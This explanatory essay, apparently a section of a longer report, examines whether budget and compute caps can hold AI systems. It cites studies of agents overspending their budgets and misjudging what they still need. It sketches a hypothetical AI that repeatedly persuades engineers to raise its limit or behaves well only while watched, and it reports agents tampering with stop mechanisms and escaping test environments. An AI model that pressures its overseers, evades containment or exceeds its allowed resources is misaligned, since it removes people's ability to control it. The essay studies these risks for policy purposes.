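A quantilizer's limit is part of how it makes decisions, so nothing external stops the system from exceeding it. Many practical budgets also depend on the system's cooperation, because the user just tells an agent how much it may spend. Two studies from 2026 suggest that current agents would often exceed such a budget even if they weren't trying to.

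*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, as agents on 765 tasks that required outside tools. Each task had a budget of 50 and 20 available tools, each with a random price between 5 and 50, so an agent could afford fewer than two calls at the average price.

| What limited the spending | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: tasks solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: tasks solved |
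|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent did not know the prices | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| The agent, which knew the prices and its spending so far | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Outside software, using Liu and colleagues' method | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Telling the agents about prices helped a lot, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about a third of the tasks, mostly by repeating failed calls and exploring unproductively. This looks more like poor planning than defiance. GPT-5 nano kept to the budget more often, partly because it was too cautious. All five methods that used outside software to block overspending kept every run within budget.

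The method in the last row also helps the agent plan. Before each tool call, it predicts the rest of the agent's plan and the plan's cost, allowing for failures. If a tool costs 10 and has a 50% chance of returning what the agent needs, the method counts its cost as 20. If the predicted total is too high, the software blocks the call and shows the agent where the plan would go wrong. Enforcing the spending limit this way helped agents solve more tasks for less money, but it increased computation. The agents used 1.7 times as many tokens with GPT-4.1 mini, and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano, as they did without price information.

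*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell how much of a budget they will need. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on box-pushing puzzles and software faults, searched for information, and managed a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run, replayed it to the same model one turn at a time, and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

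All five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them, on all four kinds of task. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually predicted failure only in the last 20%. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at these estimates. On the software faults, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 71.9%, but the resources it still needed fell within its estimated range only 30.3% of the time.

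These estimates could still save computation. Stopping a run as soon as the model labeled it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But a developer who needs a firm limit should not let the agent decide when to stop.

Both studies are about competence, and neither gave an agent a strong reason to defeat its limit. A system with such a reason might also behave well in a test. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's warning that behaving well under observation is useful to both friendly and malicious systems, so it is weak evidence of how a system will behave once its supervisors are no longer a threat to it. AI agents have already tampered with software meant to stop them and escaped from environments built to contain them.

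### Persuading people to lift the limit

If a system cannot change its limit, it may be able to persuade someone who can. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reply that a machine of human intelligence would lack the social skill for this, but their reply seems circular. The machine stays at human level because nobody removes its limits, and nobody removes them because the machine is only at human level.

The argument can avoid circularity by proceeding one day at a time. Suppose the designers install the limits before switching the machine on, and that these limits hold it at human level. If a human-level machine cannot persuade anyone to change the limits on the first day, they will still be in place on the second, when the same reasoning applies. The argument is valid, but it needs a sound starting point and a reliable step from each day to the next.

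Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that hardware limits alone may not hold a machine at human level, so it is an assumption that a capped machine starts there. A cap might also leave some abilities stronger than others. Deep Blue excelled only at chess, and a capped machine might likewise be ordinary at engineering but exceptional at persuasion.

The daily step is even weaker, because a human-level persuader can keep trying. Suppose ten engineers can raise the limit, the system asks each of them once a day, and each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the requests were independent, the system would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. They would not be fully independent, since an engineer who has refused a hundred times will probably refuse again and may become suspicious, but the system needs only one success.

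An AI system may not have to deceive anyone to get its cap raised. An agent that runs out of budget with a valuable job nearly finished can honestly argue for a larger one. *Embedded Agency* warns that adjusting a quantilizer's setting for acceptable risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A resource cap is the same kind of setting, and engineers might raise it many times for good reasons before anything went wrong.

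Petrie suggests requiring several parties to agree to each licence. This would make persuasion harder, especially if those parties never communicate with the system. Even a maximum fixed in the chip would not solve the problem, because people could still give the system more chips.

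## Where would a cap have to be set, and how long would it hold?

Even if nobody ever raised it, a cap would have to be set at a level that lets an AI be useful without being dangerous, and Bostrom's dilemma about stunting leaves open whether such a level exists. Steven Byrnes thinks that an AI able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could probably also arrange the release of a new and deadly pandemic. If he is right, a cap loose enough to allow original science would also allow a catastrophe.

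In a late 2021 conversation, the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said that powerful AI would be harder to control, partly because it was like a bomb that produces more and more gold as its owners turn it up, then ignites the atmosphere at some unpredictable setting. Ngo expected people to find more ways of controlling AI as they learned how it worked, just as details about enriching uranium made better arms control possible. Yudkowsky replied that a complicated technology is not necessarily easy to control, though he accepted that a narrow supply chain for chips might help.

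The dangerous level may also differ between skills, as Deep Blue's success at chess suggests. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, who thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could outcompete people at science. A cap set just below the level needed for general intelligence might therefore be far above what one dangerous skill needs.

### Could a lower cap be more dangerous?

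Lowering a cap seems the cautious choice, but Josh Cogliati argues in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* that it can sometimes make things worse. He compares two amounts of hardware:

- A, the least that could run any AGI;
- E, the least that could run an ethical AGI, which correctly chooses actions that do not harm other beings.

E cannot be lower than A, because an ethical AGI is still an AGI. Cogliati thinks E is probably higher, because deleting the part of the smallest ethical AGI that works out which atoms other beings are using would leave a smaller AGI that grabs whatever atoms it can. If a perfectly enforced cap lies between A and E, every AGI that fits under it is unethical. He allows that A and E could be equal, if AGIs work out ethics for themselves or if ethics is easy to add.

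One reader objected that any cap high enough to permit superintelligence would lead to everyone's death, whatever the value of E. Cogliati answered that this is true only if a superintelligence is almost certain to be unethical. If people had a 10% chance of surviving a superintelligence, setting the cap just below E instead of above it would remove that chance. The reader thought the real chance was infinitesimal.

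Even if the chance is 10%, Cogliati's conclusion needs a further condition. The total risk is the chance that somebody builds an AGI multiplied by the chance that it is unethical. Suppose that under a high cap there is a 50% chance that somebody builds an AGI, and 90% of possible AGIs are unethical. The risk is then 45%. If a lower cap makes every possible AGI unethical but reduces the chance of building one to 20%, the risk falls to 20%. When 90% of possible AGIs are unethical under the high cap, lowering it this way increases the risk only if the chance of building an AGI falls by less than a tenth. Cogliati expects more computing power to make an AGI more likely, so the lower cap seems more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it.

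Another reader argued in the comments on *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* that E falls as research advances. The reader suggested that E might be a thousand times A today, but only twice A once researchers understand how AI models work internally. Cogliati replied that he meant E as a physical constant, the minimum for any possible technology. The reader's version is more useful for choosing a cap, because developers can build only what they know how to build. If E falls with research, a cap below A gives researchers time to narrow the gap between A and E.

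### How much hardware would human-level AI need?

Yudkowsky gave the lowest estimates. He said that a superintelligence could probably write a program that thinks as well and as fast as a person on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if human researchers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close. He gave no calculation. He also rejected estimates based on the brain, arguing that biology and computers reach their results in such different ways that we can learn little about one from the other.

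Byrnes is sceptical about the 286. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he cites an objection that it is too slow to do even a few operations on each pixel of a live video. Its memory is also limited to 16 MB, which he suspects is too little to store the knowledge needed for a complicated world.

His own estimate is a 75% chance that one good gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card on sale in January 2023, could run an AGI of von Neumann's ability at human speed. The estimate is for a mature program, about three years after it becomes widely known how to write one. About 10^13 to 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses every second, and he allows one operation for each. That gives at most 10^14 operations per second, the same as Moravec's figure from the retina. The card can do 8.3 × 10^13.

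Byrnes thinks even this figure is too high, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, because a program could use the brain's methods without imitating its neurons. He compares this with software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. A perfect imitation needed a 3 GHz PC, a thousand times the console's speed, but imitations good enough to play the games had run on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s.

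His case is weaker on memory. An AGI that had to store something for each of the brain's synapses would need 10 to 100 terabytes, but Byrnes argued that an adult's knowledge would compress to 10 GB or less. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of information found in a language model, estimated the size of that information, and multiplied by ten. In 2024 he raised the upper bound to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his headline estimate, but a system at the top of the new range would not fit in the card's 24 GB of memory.

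Others expect much larger machines for the same reason. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics chips because of memory, not speed. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) suggests that models may need 10 to 100 trillion parameters, assuming greater scale is all that is missing. At 16 bits each, those parameters would fill about 830 to 8,300 cards like Byrnes's. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* adds that the card reaches its advertised speed only when multiplying dense tables of numbers, whereas few of the brain's connections are active at any moment.

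On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate from 108 people was 3 × 10^17 operations per second for an AGI five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects that they expected no important improvement in algorithms. They were also forecasting for an easier test than matching von Neumann, and he thinks a huge language model might pass that test by brute force.

The highest compute estimates are for copying a brain in detail. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* gives a range of 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second, depending on how much detail the copy needs, but adds that an AGI designed from scratch might need far less.

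| Estimate | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, with a superintelligent programmer | About 10^6 (a 286) | Judgement |
| Yudkowsky, after a century or more of human research | About 10^8 (a 1995 home computer) | Judgement |
| Byrnes | At most 10^14 | Signals between neurons |
| Metaculus, early 2023 | 3 × 10^17 | Median of 108 forecasts |
| Detailed copy of a brain | 10^18 to 10^43 | Amount of biological detail |

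The first two figures are rough conversions from the speeds of those machines. The table spans 37 orders of magnitude, or more than 11 without the copied brains. Much of this spread exists because the estimates are of different things, since a program perfected over centuries should need less hardware than the first one that works. But Byrnes and the Metaculus forecasters were both considering the first few years, and their estimates still differ by a factor of 3,000.

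According to Cogliati, MIRI has suggested restricting hardware that can do 15,840 trillion operations per second or more, and he thinks it chose that threshold to prevent superintelligence, not AGI. The threshold is about 160 times Byrnes's upper bound and about a twentieth of the Metaculus median, so it is far too loose if Byrnes is right and fairly safe if the Metaculus median is right. In *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans* (2025), Cogliati writes that he would gladly exchange his own computer for one with 512 KB of memory if that removed the danger. A limit that low would be safe on almost any of these estimates, but almost no current AI could run under it.

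A cap on training is no easier to set. Raising a person to age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of adult work, or about 6 × 10^22 operations at 10^14 operations per second. But Byrnes also cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolated from language models, that training might take several hundred million times as much computation as a year of use. At 300 million times, the total would be about 10^30 operations. A cap of 10^25 would be about 160 times too high in the first case and 100,000 times lower than necessary in the second. Byrnes doubts that which estimate is right matters much for regulation, because he expects trained models to leak, and adapting a leaked model takes little computation.

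### Why a fixed cap weakens

Even if someone sets the cap at the right level, it will not stay right, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If efficiency triples, a training run of 10^25 operations achieves what 3 × 10^25 would have achieved before, even though the operation count has not changed.

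If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

effective compute allowed = original cap × r^t

cap needed to keep capability level = original cap ÷ r^t

The difficulty is that estimates of r vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) puts it at about 3. Epoch AI estimated about 6 in December 2025, with a range from 1 to 50. In the same month, MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimated 16 to 60 for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the computation needed to match an earlier model's performance.

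*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other figures. For the whole process of building a model, it cites 3.5 from Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and 10 from Ho (2026). For the first stage of training alone, it cites 1.5 at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale, both from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

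| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Years until a fixed cap admits ten times the effective compute | What a cap of 10^25 FLOP must become after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 5.7 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| 2.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, largest scale | 2.5 | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | Epoch AI | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
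| 10 times | Ho (2026) | 1.0 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 16 times | MIRI, low | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60 times | MIRI, high | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

A fixed cap set at one hundredth of the dangerous level would lose its safety margin in about 4.2 years if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, and in little more than a year if they became 60 times as efficient each year.

Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for useful work. A cap that fell at the right rate could therefore keep a system about as useful as before, as long as the computation needed for dangerous abilities falls equally fast. This requires a legal process that can lower the cap quickly and someone who can measure r as it changes.

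A cap that keeps falling would eventually restrict computers that people have at home. One RTX 4090 running at its full rated speed for a year does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. A cap that starts at 10^25 operations and falls threefold each year would reach that figure after seven and a half years. At sixfold a year it would take about four and a half years, and at sixtyfold about two. From then on, the authorities would have to monitor individual graphics cards as well as data centres.

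Yudkowsky made a similar prediction after Ngo mentioned an OpenAI result that software improvements had cut the computation needed for an image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Yudkowsky accepted that governments in full control of the relevant chips might keep AGI contained through seven years of such improvements, if there was no temptation to turn the AGI up and its dangerous settings were clearly marked. He worried more about a new approach as important as deep learning, after which governments would need to control individual chips.

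### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues' figure of 3 covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers now do much more work after pretraining, such as training models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times the pretraining would have, though reasoning models cost much more to run. Estimates for the whole process include such gains.

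Catch-up progress can also be faster because a developer who wants to match an existing model knows that the goal is possible and can train a new model on the old one's answers. This suggests that the right rate for estimating how long a cap would hold depends on who is under it. The catch-up rate applies if the cap binds one company while others go on building stronger models that it can learn from. If the cap binds everyone, that rate may be too high, because nobody has a stronger model to copy.

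Cunningham and colleagues point out that estimates of training compute for models released since 2024 are uncertain because companies publish so little. Without reliable estimates, nobody can tell how much of a new model's ability came from better methods and how much from a larger training run.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculations above assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time. Most saved less than half the computation, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. After adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

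They attribute much of the difference to improvements that save a larger share of computation as training runs grow. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy performance target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to a large training run of 2023, they estimate a 352-fold saving. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data adds another 3.7-fold, and smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold.

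This would make a cap hold longer in two ways. Improvements that help only in larger runs would be worthless under it, and researchers might never discover them because they look unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms.

But the low rates of progress come from very small training runs. A cap of 10^25 operations is nearly 800 times the size of the 2023 reference run, which used 1.3 × 10^22, so developers under the cap would keep the full benefit of the Transformer. They would lose only the improvements that need runs larger than the cap, and nobody knows how many of those remain.

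The evidence for the effect is also indirect. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure relies on extrapolating a trend far beyond that size, and a small error in the trend's slope would change the figure a lot. Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect in data on published models and found it negligible. Their data include much larger models, but the researchers could not change one feature at a time, as they could in an experiment.

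Estimates of progress also depend on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because their advantage over it increases with scale, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Under a fixed cap, the runs would stop growing, and so would their advantage over the LSTM. Some of the historical rate of progress would therefore disappear as soon as the cap took effect, which is a reason to treat the table's figures as too pessimistic for a cap that binds everyone.

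### If AI speeds up the research

The opposite danger is that r rises because AI systems do more of the research. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI writes better software for AI, including training methods and ways to use compute while a model runs. Such a loop could weaken a cap on training compute faster every year.

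Cunningham and colleagues calculate when the loop would sustain itself without more training compute or researchers. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency improves with extra research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. Measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, they estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the third at 6.5. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make research more than about 15% more productive.

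The best available figure is lower, at about 9% per point, compounded. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they see signs that the gain per point is growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

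Below the threshold, progress would gradually slow if every other input stopped growing. But under a cap on the size of each training run, a company could still hire more researchers and run more small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the other 90% could continue under the cap, including the experiments that make the next capped run more effective.

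## Can governments cap computation for everyone?

A cap that only one company adopts leaves its competitors free to build stronger models, so most people who want to cap training compute want governments to do it. Governments already use training compute in law, but mainly as a threshold above which developers take on extra duties, rather than as a cap they are forbidden to exceed.

The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may still train and sell the model, and it can try to persuade the Commission that the model is less risky than its size suggests. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026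 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them. Keep the Future Human objects that the Act is hard to enforce against American companies, exempts military AI, and does nothing to stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

The United States briefly had a threshold too. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since rescinded it. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes a stricter version that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026. Models above a certain amount of compute would have to pass outside tests for four kinds of danger, and the government could block a model that failed. This is still a threshold, because the compute figure only determines which models need testing.

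A badly chosen threshold does less damage than a badly chosen cap. If a threshold is too low, some harmless models go through unnecessary tests, whereas a cap that is too low prevents people from building them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 on roughly this basis, arguing that training compute is a good first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look but should not decide what happens to them. Their argument therefore gives little support to a cap. Sara Hooker argued the same year that even thresholds were a mistake, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

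### Aguirre's limits on training and speed

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) proposed two worldwide caps, one on the total computation used to produce a neural network and one on how fast the finished network may run. Aguirre argued that training compute is easy to measure and had proved a good guide to a model's abilities. It is also scarce, like enriched uranium. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips.

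The first version of the essay left the values of the caps open, but it discussed what they might be. GPT-4's training took about 10^25 FLOP, and Aguirre thought this might be close to the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. For speed, he estimated what GPT-4 would need to keep up with human thought:

560 trillion operations per token × 7 tokens per second ≈ 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

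A later version of the essay used 10^26 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s as example caps. In 2025, Keep the Future Human proposed a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the earlier figure, and a speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, ten thousand times the earlier figure. It also proposed required reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

The new training cap exceeded the computation used in any training run at the time, so it would not have stopped anyone immediately. The change in the speed cap matters more. Aguirre originally wanted a speed cap because people cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs dramatically faster than they do. At 10^16 FLOP/s, GPT-4 could write about 18 tokens per second, two and a half times his estimate of the human pace. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it could write about 180,000 tokens per second, 25,000 times the human pace. Newer models may need more computation per token, but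 a cap this high can hardly keep a system at a speed people can follow. In practice, it limits the data centre running one system to about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out how the caps could come into force:

1. The US government asks all companies that are based in the US, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It can lift this pause if other countries refuse to take similar steps.
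2. Within about a year, developers have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers add controls so that a tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, needs regular permission from an outside "governor" to keep computing.
3. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips sign an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Export controls restrict access to the best hardware for countries that do not join.
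4. Chips report their use directly to the agency. It can lower the caps as algorithms improve, or raise them if someone can prove that larger systems would be safe.

Keep the Future Human claims only that such caps would probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence. A cap would have to be quite low to rule out AGI that could cause severe disruption, so the plan relies on licences and strict legal liability instead. Keep the Future Human also concedes that as hardware gets faster, the system would gradually cover smaller clusters and perhaps single chips, and that people would object to the surveillance.

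### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants a much lower cap. Its draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no approval.

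The table compares what would happen to new training runs of various sizes under the EU's law and the two proposals. The figure for GPT-4 is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Size of the run | EU AI Act | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | No extra duties | Allowed | Inspectors must approve |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | No extra duties | Allowed | Banned |
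| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | Extra duties | Allowed, but must register | Banned |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP | Extra duties | Banned | Banned |

Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cap below the largest models of the time because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because they expected better algorithms to make future models of the same size more capable. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

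Many of the larger models are open-weight, so a treaty could not take them back. The draft therefore lets people keep using them but bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the training caps. Sixteen H100s working at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with undeclared chips could break the lower cap but would find it hard to reach the higher one. The treaty might later have to reduce the number to eight, the figure defended on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

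Smaller groups of chips are harder to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They note that the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A treaty on AI may have to leave out small groups of chips for the same reason.

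The most controversial part of the draft would ban research that makes general AI more capable, to stop better algorithms from eventually making home computers dangerous. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, and propose to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They dislike restricting research, but think that a cap on computation alone would fail.

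In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both agreed to keep it. Either country could therefore stop the caps from keeping up with progress.

Numerical caps have worked between rivals. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues point out that a number avoids arguments about what vaguer wording means. But a bomb test is a single event that other countries can detect from far away. A training run can take months, looks much like other work in a data centre, and can stop and start again elsewhere.

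### What happened to exact limits on chips

The US government has tried exact technical limits on AI hardware, though to hold back China rather than to cap everyone. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on how fast they calculate and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 at AI work but exchanged data more slowly.

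A year later, the government dropped the test for data exchange and instead restricted chips by their calculating speed, alone or in relation to their size. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly but had a large, fast memory. Memory usually limits how fast a language model writes its answer, so the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its calculating speed. The government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then agreed a few months later to allow sales again.

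The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Its engineers worked around the slow connections by having the chips exchange most of their data while they were calculating. Scher and colleagues describe V3 as close to the best models of August 2025. The first rule therefore gave DeepSeek's engineers extra work but didn't stop them from training such a model.

Nvidia could get around the rule by changing the chip because the rule measured the chip's features. A cap on total operations would not have this weakness, because an operation counts the same on an H800 as on an H100, but a rule that measures training runs gives developers a reason to change the run instead.

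### How developers could get round a cap on training

The simplest way to evade a cap is to divide a large training run among smaller clusters. Suppose someone keeps 160 H100s in ten groups of 16 at different addresses. If the groups worked together without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days, instead of the two years one group would need alone. They would lose some speed, but developers have already trained models over ordinary long-distance connections.

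Scher and colleagues try to close this loophole with a broad definition. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines are faster than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners have networked them to do a job together. The last condition covers the ten addresses. But an inspector would have to discover that the groups were cooperating, which means tracking sales of small numbers of chips and perhaps watching their owners. The draft asks governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor such sales. It does not require them to register every chip, because Scher and colleagues expect few powerful chips to be unaccounted for once the larger groups are on record. They also count on whistleblowers to help reveal new groups.

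A developer could also split a run into stages, training a model up to the cap and then continuing under another name. The cap could instead apply to all the training a model has ever had, and Keep the Future Human does this by adding any later fine-tuning to the original total. As drafted, the treaty by Scher and colleagues seems to judge each later run separately, so ten further runs of just under 10^23 FLOP could nearly double the computation used to train a model already at the cap. The inspectors would have to approve each of these runs and would presumably notice. With a running total, anyone who adapts a model would need a reliable record of its history, including a small company that downloaded it for free.

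Failed experiments raise a similar problem. Under the counting rules in Keep the Future Human, a model's total excludes the computation used to train trial models that a person decides to discard. A developer could therefore train a hundred models of 9 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best, and report only 1% of the computation. Counting the trials would close the gap but also penalise developers for ordinary testing, including tests that make a model safer.

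Another loophole is to move work from training to inference. A developer can train a model below the cap, then let it reason for much longer or try each problem many times. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that this shift weakens any policy based on training compute, because a model's abilities then depend partly on how much its users spend on running it. AISI's hacking tests have since shown that the effect can be large.

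Keep the Future Human proposes an amendment that caps the total computation behind each output, counting both training and the work on that answer. A model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would have 10^26 left for any one answer, which it would use up in about 12 days at the maximum speed. A model trained with the full 10^27 could not legally answer anything. Developers would have to choose between a larger model and longer reasoning, so they would gain nothing by moving work from one to the other.

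But the operator would have to track everything that went into each answer, including output from other AI systems. The speed cap could also restrict ordinary services. *Keep the Future Human* estimates a model's speed from the total speed of the cluster running it. By that measure, one system thinking 25,000 times faster than a person looks the same as 25,000 people each talking to a chatbot at normal speed. Telling them apart would require someone to inspect what the cluster is doing, which would make the rule more intrusive.

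Scher and colleagues would place few limits on inference. They would let inspectors slow the connections between chips, since training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a model does. They acknowledge that checking that nobody is training a new model is far easier than checking that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous. They accept this gap because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to help much in building superintelligence.

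That judgement now looks out of date. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, and that AI already surpasses people at many aspects of software development and hacking. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If today's models are dangerous to run, a cap on new training would come too late to deal with them. Scher and colleagues warned that a treaty would then have to control inference as well.

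The last loophole is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can pick up much of the large one's ability with far less computation. Keep the Future Human counts the large model's training computation as part of the small model's total. If the large model took 8 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one takes 10^24, the small one's total is 8.01 × 10^26.

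This works when a developer deliberately copies one model, but much of the text on the internet now comes from AI. The counting rule includes any earlier computation that could have affected the result, unless a person has made "a significant change" to the material in between. If a developer trains on web pages that include unedited text from three models, each trained separately with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the new model would start at 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, already over the cap. The developer would have to identify all such text or persuade a regulator that people had changed it significantly, so applying the rule would require judgement as well as counting.

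Scher and colleagues would instead give inspectors access to the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP to check whether a developer was using another model's outputs. This would expose trade secrets and private data to foreign officials and would not cover smaller runs.

### Proposals for a cap in 2026

No government or company appears to have adopted a compute cap for safety by early December 2026. The closest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

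Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU's law uses the same number, but the pause would make it a temporary cap. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was trained with twice that many operations, so the pause would apply to many companies besides the leading ones.

The permanent ban on superintelligence sets no numerical limit. The sponsors' announcement, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. MeriTalk quotes a summary of the bill that also includes AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say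 that current models already meet this second description. A court could decide whether a developer had passed 10^25 operations much more easily than whether a model met that description.

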